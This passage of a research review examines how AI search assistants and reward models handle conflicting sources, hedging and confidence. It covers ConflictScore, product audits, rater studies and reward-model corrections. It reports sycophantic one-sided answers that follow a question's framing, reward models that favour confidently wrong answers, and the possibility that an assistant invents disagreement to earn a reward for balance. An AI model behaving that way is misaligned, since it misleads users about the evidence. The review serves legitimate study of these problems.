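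Under the grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), an agent can acknowledge the conflict in either its reasoning or its answer, so it could pass by noting the conflict only in reasoning that the user never reads. Tests that provide no documents, such as *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), instead measure which conflicting claims a model can recall from memory.

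### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A pass or fail for a whole answer doesn't show which statement is the problem. For *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity in September 2025, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It found reliable pages with differing views but replied, "Yes, it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated," without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies. Many existing measures would give this answer full marks because they accept any claim that at least one document supports.

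ConflictScore, published in June 2026, instead compares every claim with every document. A language model first splits the answer into short factual claims. It then labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first of two scores, ConflictScore-Count, is the share of conflicted claims:

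$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of conflicted claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

In Liu and colleagues' example, 4 of an answer's 6 claims are conflicted, so its CS-C is 0.67 (lower is better).

The second score, ConflictScore-Ratio, takes account of how many documents are on each side. If $D_i^+$ is the set of documents that support claim $i$ and $D_i^-$ the set that contradict it, then for an answer with $n$ claims

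$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

A claim that nine documents support and one contradicts adds 0.1 to the sum, and an even split adds 0.5. A claim that every relevant document contradicts adds 1, so CS-R also penalises errors that don't involve a conflict between sources. The answer in the example has a CS-R of 0.38.

A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, so an answer can avoid a bad score by qualifying its claims. For example, pages that recommend vaccination and pages that list exceptions would both support "Most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not."

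To check the labelling, Liu and colleagues combined five existing datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 claims with documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly decided whether a claim was conflicted in 93% of cases. They examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the original datasets. This is good evidence that the method can find conflicted claims, but the test didn't cover how well it splits answers into claims.

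Liu and colleagues then had three models write a three-paragraph report on the subject of each of 100 controversial questions, using pages that disagreed. One prompt didn't mention conflicts. In a second, they asked the models to consider all perspectives and hedge where appropriate. In the third, they gave detailed rules, including to attribute information to its source and note conflicts explicitly.

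| Model | CS-C, plain prompt | CS-C, request for balance | CS-C, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were conflicted regardless of the prompt, and the detailed rules made Qwen's score worse. These results seem to contradict the large gains on NatConfQA, but the score depends heavily on how the software splits an answer into claims, so an answer that reports a disagreement well can still score badly.

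The fasting question shows how. The flat answer "Fasting helps people with diabetes" is a single claim with two of the three passages for it and one against, so its CS-C is 1 and its CS-R is 1/3. Now take the answer "Two sources report benefits, while a third advises people with diabetes not to fast." If the software keeps this as one claim, all three passages support at least part of it, and both scores are 0. If it splits the sentence into "Fasting helps people with diabetes" and "People with diabetes should not fast", both claims are conflicted. CS-C is 1 again, and CS-R is

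$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The answer that reports the disagreement would then get a worse CS-R than the answer that leaves out the warning. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules had a similar effect, since telling a model to attribute its statements encourages sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y". The small effect of the prompts therefore doesn't prove that the models ignored them. NatConfQA is the better guide here because answers score higher on it when they identify which claims conflict.

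ConflictScore may be more useful as a warning to the model. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model first answered using ten Google results. ConflictScore then checked the answer, and the model tried again with the conflicts pointed out. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by one to two and a half points for three other models. Part of the gain came from asking the models to take more care with the evidence. Compared with a prompt that did only that, the conflict warnings added 2.2 points for Gemini and about one point for the others.

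On questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. In one mistake, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore. On its second attempt, it wrongly answered that chewing it is illegal, because that claim appeared on several of the pages. The models always had to choose one option, so the test shows that information about conflicts can improve a single answer, but not that the models would tell a reader about the conflicts.

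### Audits of search products

A commercial assistant searches for its own documents and follows instructions that outsiders usually can't see, so laboratory results may not apply to it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used automated browsers to put 303 questions to public search assistants and to "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. Of these questions, 168 were about debated subjects from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides.

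GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral on the position in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. The audit counted a one-sided answer as overconfident if its wording received the highest confidence rating.

| Product, August 2025 | Statements per answer | One-sided | One-sided and strongly confident |
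|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Even a long report counted as balanced if it included one opposing statement. Lack of space can't explain the failures, because GPT-5 deep research averaged more than 140 statements per answer across all the questions, and over half of its answers to the debate questions were still one-sided.

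An earlier audit, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), found that Perplexity, You.com and BingChat gave one-sided answers to 50–80% of questions of the same kind. Perplexity wrote the longest answers and was the most one-sided. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report the same range for these ordinary search modes and the same average length for Perplexity, 18.8 statements. Their figures may be reused from the earlier audit, so they are weak evidence that nothing had changed by 2025.

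The wording of the questions probably raised all of these rates. One of them was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks this is asking for reasons for one position, and an assistant that lists them is doing what it was asked. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues see this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user's view. They found that when GPT-5 deep research was given opposite versions of the same question, it gave a one-sided answer to each, supporting the view in that version. The results don't show how the same products would answer a neutrally worded question.

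The audit also can't show whether a one-sided answer came from the assistant's writing or from its search results. A search for reasons why alternative energy will fail may return only pages that say it will, in which case the assistant's sources would not conflict. The measure of one-sidedness is based only on the answer, not on whether the retrieved pages contained the other side. DeepTRACE therefore shows how often users received one side of a public debate, not how often an assistant left out a conflict between its sources.

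The last column of the table shows that one-sided answers were not always worded confidently. Copilot's answers were the most one-sided, but none of the one-sided ones received the highest confidence rating. Perplexity's deep research mode gave one-sided answers in 63.1% of cases, but answers that were both one-sided and strongly confident in only 5.6%. The more cautious answers still left out the opposing case, so a user who took their wording as a sign of balance would have been wrong.

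## Do people mark down answers that report disagreement?

Preference training can teach assistants to leave out disagreements only if raters tend to choose one-sided answers over answers that report disagreement. Researchers could easily test this directly by writing two answers to the fasting question from the same three passages, equal in length and clarity, with the warning for people with diabetes in only one. Half the raters would see the passages next to the answers, and the other half would see only the answers.

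Raters who can read the source passages may notice that the flat "yes" leaves out a warning, while other raters may find it clearer. If only raters without the passages preferred the flat answer, developers could fix the problem by showing them the passages. That wouldn't help if both groups preferred it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people mark down answers that report disagreement between sources, although a limited search could have missed one. Most of the available evidence is about hedging. The rest is about answers that cover several opinions, usually on political or social questions and without conflicting documents for the rater to compare.

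Raters' instructions could also affect the result. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) includes the guidelines for people who compared pairs of answers with cited sources. Raters had to favour convincing answers and ask, "Does the answer convince you that the answer is correct?" An accurate report that sources disagree about fasting might not convince anyone of a single answer, so even a rater who wanted to hear both sides could still mark it down to follow the developers' guidelines.

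### Expressions of doubt in preference data

The best-known evidence that raters penalise doubt comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They examined four datasets used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI, one with comparisons of summaries and the other with comparisons of answers written from web searches. The others were a synthetic dataset and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. They searched each text for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of emphatic certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain".

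Raters disliked doubt only slightly, and they did not prefer emphatic certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and emphatic expressions appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. If the datasets contain as many chosen texts as rejected ones, raters rejected about 53 of every 100 texts with expressions of doubt and 52 of every 100 emphatic texts.

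In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with expressions of doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones. If 9% means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference in reward of

$$\ln\frac{54.5}{45.5} \approx 0.18$$

A reward model that learned the raters' choices accurately would therefore give doubt only a mild penalty.

Even this mild penalty may not be a reaction to the hedged wording. The texts differed in many other ways, and a model is more likely to write "I'm not sure" when its answer is poor, so raters may have rejected those answers for their quality rather than for the hedge.

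We can also learn little from the count about reports of disagreement. Zhou and colleagues took their 105 expressions of doubt from models' answers to multiple-choice questions that came without documents. They would probably have counted a sentence such as "Two studies found a benefit and a third did not" as plain text. The comparisons of answers written from web searches may well contain such sentences, but nobody appears to have counted them or repeated the original count on newer preference data.

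### From raters to models

Zhou and colleagues then tested the OpenAssistant reward model itself. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each with a reply that stopped before the answer, such as "I think it's". The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic openings 0.82 and doubtful openings −1.86.

These differences are far larger than those in the raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of about 5.9 between plain and doubtful openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one, and the gap of 3.2 between plain and emphatic openings corresponds to a 96% chance. But the reward model had learned from finished texts, so its scores for unfinished sentences may mean little. The probe suggests that the reward model had learned to react to doubtful wording, but it can't show how much a hedge would lower a complete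 answer's score. Later tests of reward models used complete answers.

The researchers also compared models before and after preference training. When asked to state their confidence, OpenAI's original GPT-3 model and a version with only supervised training both used more expressions of doubt than of certainty. A later version trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty, though OpenAI may also have changed other things between versions. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but that comparison couldn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised training before it.

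This reversal is hard to explain from the rater data alone, since raters slightly disliked emphatic wording too. OpenAI and Meta also used their own preference data, which may have had different patterns. Of the nine models Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, six used emphatic expressions significantly more often than doubtful ones, but Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant did the opposite.

With a standard prompt, only about 5% of the models' answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked the models to say how sure they were, the wording was some guide to accuracy. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A rater who didn't know the facts but distrusted the doubtful answers would often have been right.

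*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this in a more controlled way by varying how assertive the outputs were. People preferred the more assertive ones, and the tone also affected how they marked errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that raters did not prefer emphatic certainty, because a text can sound assertive by stating everything plainly, without claiming to be "100% certain".

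### The claim that raters prefer confident errors

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes the much stronger claim that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate answer with hedges. If so, preference training would reward errors as well as omissions.

The evidence for this is weak. DeVilling calls his paper conceptual and presents no new data. For the claim about raters, he cites a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models on people's choices between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Those choices don't show how people weigh accuracy against hedging when they want an answer to a question. He also cites a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to those of doctors. Nobody independently checked the accuracy of the answers, so the comparison can't show that evaluators preferred wrong ones.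 The counts by Zhou and colleagues can't show this either, because they don't record which texts were correct.

DeVilling also treats hedges and disagreement reports as the same thing. His example of a suitably humble answer states that historians still debate why Bronze Age societies collapsed, then lists invasion by the "Sea Peoples", climate change and economic breakdown as possible causes. An assistant could say this with full confidence. Even if raters mark down "I'm not confident about this answer", they may not object to an accurate account of a historical debate.

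### Answers that cover several views

On controversial questions, raters may prefer answers that cover more than one view. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this directly in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*. They wrote three versions of an answer to each of ten questions. For a question about Watergate's effect on Richard Nixon's legacy, one version covered both the damage to his reputation and its partial recovery, another concentrated on the damage but briefly mentioned his achievements, and the third covered only the damage.

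Twenty-seven American crowd workers each read one version of every answer. They were more satisfied with answers that gave the different views equal coverage, and the effect was small to medium. Satisfaction also correlated with how balanced an answer seemed (0.79).

This is evidence against a general dislike of hearing a second view, but it doesn't settle the question for preference training. Raters in preference training usually compare two answers side by side, which these workers never did. The versions differed in the views they covered, not in whether they reported a contradiction between sources. The questions may also have led workers to prefer balanced answers. One asked for the pros and cons of labelling genetically modified food, so a one-sided answer would have been incomplete.

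In a second experiment, Łajewska and colleagues planted factual errors. One answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain for its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce. The 96 workers didn't reliably notice such errors, which had no significant effect on their satisfaction. Missing or invalid sources didn't lower their confidence either. People who can tell that an answer covers only one view may still be unable to tell whether the other view is real. If raters reward balance without checking it, an assistant could earn the same reward for inventing a disagreement as for reporting a real one.

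In a much larger study of political questions, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 wrote one answer supporting each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants rated answers one at a time, without knowing how the researchers had produced them.

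| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People most liked answers that gave only their own side, but their approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only about 0.06 lower on average when the answer also gave the other side. They strongly disliked balanced answers in 4% of ratings, compared with 14% for one-sided answers.

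The drop in approval varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percentage points when the answer included the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". Some raters will always see a second position as false balance, and they may be right when the question is factual.

These results allow a rough estimate of when a balanced answer would do better in a mixed group. Let $p$ be the share of raters on the liberal side. The average approval of the liberal answer is $0.75p + 0.47(1-p)$, and that of the balanced answer is $0.69p + 0.68(1-p)$. The two are equal when

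$$0.06p = 0.21(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{7}{9} \approx 78\%$$

The liberal or conservative answer gets a higher average rating than the balanced answer only if more than about 78% of raters share its political leaning.

Preference training could lose part of this advantage, because a comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose 60% of raters are liberal and everyone chooses the answer they approve of more. The liberal answer would be chosen over the balanced one in 60% of comparisons, even though its average approval would be 0.64 and the balanced answer's 0.69. In practice, people with only a mild preference would sometimes choose the other answer, which would help the balanced one. Still, collecting ratings as comparisons could produce a preference for one-sided answers in a group that mostly approves of balanced ones.

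Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes over values rather than facts. No study can show that one side is right about school vouchers, so neither side's supporters have to hear that the evidence is against them. By contrast, someone who asks whether fasting is safe probably wants an answer they can act on more than a balanced account of both sides.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost when preference data record only one winning answer. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three people judging each answer. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.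 If raters accept both dates but the training data record only one as the winner, the model doesn't learn that the other was also acceptable.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The study shows that these raters were generous, but not that they valued pluralism. It also can't show how they felt about balanced answers, because the models didn't reliably write the balanced versions the researchers had intended. It is useful for preference training because it shows that an answer can lose a comparison and still be acceptable.

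Users of search tools have also shown interest in more variety. *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine* (2021) reports that people benefited from direct and diverse answers to debated questions. According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), users preferred the diverse perspectives to lists of results ranked by relevance. We can't tell from that comparison how they would have rated a fluent, one-sided paragraph. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, 19 of 21 participants encountered AI answers that needed more sources, and some noticed that an answer seemed to draw on just one. But they were judging the range of sources, so they may have wanted more evidence for a single answer.

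### How uncertainty and conflict affect trust

Research on advice suggests that people react more to how an adviser expresses uncertainty than to the uncertainty itself. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), participants received advice and then forecast events such as the results of sports games. They marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a range of outcomes or a probability. When they had to choose between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

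An adviser can say "There's a 60% chance of a home win" with complete confidence, and an AI assistant can likewise report that sources disagree without sounding doubtful. If people respond to AI answers as they do to advisers, a clearly worded report of disagreement could avoid much of the penalty for saying "I'm not sure".

Trust in published facts also seems to hold up fairly well when reports include uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than numbers. For the fasting question, this favours saying specifically what each study found over saying "the evidence is somewhat mixed".

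People may react differently when uncertainty comes from disagreement. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred two sources that gave the same vague answer to two that gave precise but conflicting answers, even when both pairs were equally informative. By that logic, someone would rather hear two witnesses both say that a car was "blue or green" than hear one say "blue" and the other "green". Participants also saw conflicting sources as less credible.

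Gustafson and Rice (2020) found a similar contrast in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. In the experiments they reviewed, error ranges and probabilities had positive effects on audiences or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. Raters might therefore dislike reports of disagreement more than hedges. Smithson's result also suggests that raters might favour the vague compromises that models sometimes write, such as "Fasting may help some people", because these hide the conflict.

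Smithson's participants judged the sources themselves, so his results don't settle how people would judge an assistant that only reports the sources' disagreement. A reader who learns that health websites contradict each other could lose trust in the websites, the assistant, or both. The reader could also trust the assistant more for pointing out the problem. Only the reader's opinion of the assistant's answer would enter the preference data.

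### Liking an answer and using it well

Even if raters dislike expressions of doubt, seeing them may help raters make better decisions. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game about little-known capital cities. In each of 50 rounds, a player saw an answer from an imaginary AI agent and either relied on it or chose to look the answer up later. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. Since half of the answers were wrong, a player who always relied on the agent would have finished with no points.

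In one version, Marvin sounded certain whenever it was right and doubtful whenever it was wrong. Players made the right choice in 97% of rounds. After the first 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones. Most people would probably do worse with a real assistant, because no real assistant's wording matches its accuracy so perfectly, and because the researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove careless ones. Each version also had only 25 players.

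False confidence did more lasting harm than excessive doubt in this game. In another version, Marvin gave five confident but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining rounds, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable again. When the five misleading answers were instead correct but needlessly doubtful, players chose correctly in 66% of the first 20 rounds and 98% of the rest.

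People also read confidence into answers that didn't express any. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the openings of Marvin's answers. Participants relied on about 86% of plain openings and 89% of emphatic ones, but less than 10% of doubtful ones. An assistant that leaves out a conflict can therefore seem certain without using words like "definitely".

Expressions of doubt can help with more serious questions too. In one study, 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to replies from a fictional AI search engine. Replies that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, but their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Reports of disagreement are also usually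 impersonal, so an assistant may need to state the conflict prominently for readers to act on it.

In one study, 252 people read one or more AI-written passages that answered the same question. Inconsistencies between the passages made the AI seem less capable to them but improved their comprehension. The study didn't test disagreement between independent websites, and better comprehension doesn't guarantee a better decision. But if these readers had rated the AI on how capable it seemed, they would have marked it down for inconsistencies that helped them understand the subject.

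A loss of trust may even be useful if it leads people to check an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (correlation −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." But trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence, and a correlation can't show that reducing trust would make them check more.

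People who do see a conflict still have to decide whom to believe. When Liu and colleagues asked annotators to pick the correct answer from conflicting search snippets, their most common reason for choosing an answer was that it was the most popular one in the snippets. They also considered how trustworthy the sources were and relied on common sense. An answer that reports only how many sources are on each side would encourage readers to pick the most popular answer too, even when several of the sources have copied each other.

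## Do reward models and AI judges penalize doubt, and can the penalty be removed?

Judging by the available counts, raters seem to dislike doubtful wording only slightly. If assistants learn to avoid it much more strongly than that, it may be because the reward model, or an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare answers) used in its place, penalizes doubt more than people do.

Researchers usually test whether reward models and AI judges penalize doubt by adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or a confidence score to an answer and changing as little else as possible. This measures the penalty for hedging, but not for reporting that sources disagree. None of the studies discussed here tests a reward model or judge on prompts with conflicting sources.

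### Confidence scores on identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, two models gave a fairly wide range of ratings before preference training and mostly high ratings afterward. One was trained with a reward model and the other with DPO.

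To look for the cause, the researchers used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse of the pair. Since only the number differed, neither length nor quality can explain the higher rating. But ordinary preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had little training on them.

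Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, both named after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers attach a high and a low confidence score to both answers in each pair, then minimise the error

$$-\log \sigma\left(R_{\text{better, high}} - R_{\text{better, low}}\right) - \log \sigma\left(R_{\text{worse, low}} - R_{\text{worse, high}}\right)$$

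where $R$ is the reward. This is the usual reward model error applied twice. It teaches the model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones.

The second repair, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and adjusts its scores while the assistant trains. The software removes the confidence statement and gets a reward $\hat{r}$ for the bare answer. It then compares this with $\Delta$, a running average of recent rewards:

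$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average reward is 1.0. An answer with a reward of 1.2 gets an adjusted reward of 1.36 if it states 90% confidence and 1.08 if it states 20%. An answer with a reward of 0.8 gets 0.64 at 90% confidence and 0.92 at 20%. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward only when the reward model scores the answer above the running average.

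The table shows Llama3-8B's calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised training | 20.8 | 9.3 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 6.8 | 42.5 |
| PPO with requests for confidence, original reward model | 22.2 | 9.6 | 54.8 |
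| PPO-M | 12.1 | 2.7 | 39.9 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 3.2 | 34.9 |

PPO-M used the same requests for confidence as the version with the original reward model, so the 15-point difference between them on TruthfulQA comes from the reward model.

Ordinary PPO, in which the model wasn't asked for confidence scores during training, reduced calibration error on these three datasets. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, which fits most of their results for another model, Mistral-7B, but not these. The error probably fell partly because Llama became more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays high. Calibration worsened most clearly when the assistant stated its confidence during training and the unrepaired reward model could reward it for doing so.

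The two repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, had few side effects. Accuracy on the three datasets stayed within two points of ordinary PPO's. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

But the repaired models' confidence scores weren't clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 65% of the time with ordinary PPO, 61% with PPO-M and 59% with PPO-C (ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%). Much of the improvement in calibration therefore probably came from lower confidence overall rather than lower confidence in wrong answers specifically.

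### Direct wrong answers and hedged right ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested hedges in words. They begin with the order in which a reward model that is capable of a task should rank four answers:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ means that the answer expresses uncertainty. If someone asks for 7 × 8, the best reply is "The answer is 56." The second best is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 56," and the third is the same uncertain reply with 54 instead of 56. "The answer is 54" is the worst because it is wrong and expresses no uncertainty.

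The researchers tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Three came from Skywork, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. All five generally scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a hedge. The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

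Hedging a correct answer often made the models choose a wrong one instead. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | After correction | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 27–39% | 44–49% |
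| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 2–10% | 50–83% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 3–24% | 60–70% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 6–63% | 57–80% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 1–10% | 47–76% |

The percentages are ranges across the four sets of questions, and a negative loss means the hedge helped. DeBERTa's loss may be the smallest partly because its choices were already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

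The correction works on the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads an answer. Fein and colleagues feed it many answers with and without the hedge, take the average activation for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They call this a linear probe. For each new answer with activation $h$, they remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ before the model computes its reward:

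$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

As a toy example, suppose a direct answer has the activation (3, 0), its hedged version has (3, 4), and the reward is the first number minus half the second. The direct answer gets 3 and the hedged one gets 1. The hedging direction is (0, 1), so the correction sets the second number to zero, and both answers get 3. Real activations have many more numbers, and hedging doesn't fall neatly along one direction, so the correction can leave some of the difference. The method needs no retraining, and the researchers built their probes from about 500 to 1,200 examples per set of questions.

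Removing the penalty can create a reward for needless doubt. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 93–100% of cases before the correction and 59–74% after it. It therefore now preferred an unnecessary hedge on at least a quarter of these questions, although the researchers had ranked the direct version higher. On questions the model had gotten wrong, its preference for the direct version of the correct answer fell further, from 87–100% to 23–51%.

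The correction barely changed the models' general ability to pick better answers. On RewardBench2, accuracy changed by less than one point for four of the models and fell by 2.2 points for DeBERTa. When the correction did change a model's choice, the newly preferred answer tended to express more uncertainty. In 257 such cases, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each answer from 1 to 10. The original models' preferred answers averaged 2.4, and the corrected models' preferred answers averaged 3.3.

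The correction also made some models' rewards less spread out. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap in reward between better and worse answers on RewardBench2 shrank from 10.7 to 7.6. If a developer kept $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting point, the same, training would push the assistant less strongly towards good answers.

A similar correction for explicit labels ("confidence: low", "medium" or "high") gave mixed results. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which was already better calibrated, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 because the correction removed useful information along with the bias. Applying the correction at half strength kept that model's correlation at 0.35.

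Fein and colleagues showed that developers can remove most of the hedging penalty from a reward model. They didn't train an assistant on the corrected rewards, so their results don't show how often such an assistant would hedge or whether it would hedge in the right places.

### How AI judges react to hedges

For AI judges, the main benchmark is EMBER, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) present in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, used GPT-4o to add emphatic or doubtful phrases, and had people check and edit the results. A judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer. It had to decide only whether the answer was correct, so the added phrases should not have changed its verdict.

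As a judge, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, 90.1% when they contained emphatic phrases, and only 47.8% when they contained a hedge. The much larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8% of the plain answers and 91.8% of the hedged ones. Wording affected all five judges in the study, including GPT-4o, but it affected the larger ones less.

Adding hedges also raised the share of GPT-4's wrong answers that Llama-3-8B correctly rejected, from 46.8% to 87.2%. If a developer tested the model only on wrong answers, its bias against hedges would look like an improvement.

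Some of the added phrases expressed more than mild doubt. One answer began, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and then named the character an actor played. A small judge model might reasonably have scored that as a refusal. It isn't clear how much of the penalty came from such openings.

EMBER also contains 823 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer to an instruction, with various combinations of emphatic, plain and doubtful wording. The judges again tended to favour plain wording most and doubtful wording least. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues added hedges to a stronger model's answers and had the judges compare them with a weaker model's. Over 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model.

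People judged the answers by their correctness, not their wording. This suggests that AI judges can penalize doubt when people don't. But someone who marks an answer as correct may still prefer a more confident one, so the result doesn't show how raters in preference training would choose.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, looked for the same penalty in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). A pilot with 80 answers seemed to show a large one. GPT-4o-mini, the only judge they used, accepted 95% of correct direct answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. When they read the errors, they found that some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi.

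They rewrote the sentences and built a set of 5,120 answers from 320 questions, with direct and hedged versions of a right and a wrong answer in each language. The penalty disappeared, with GPT-4o-mini accepting 99.84% of correct direct answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

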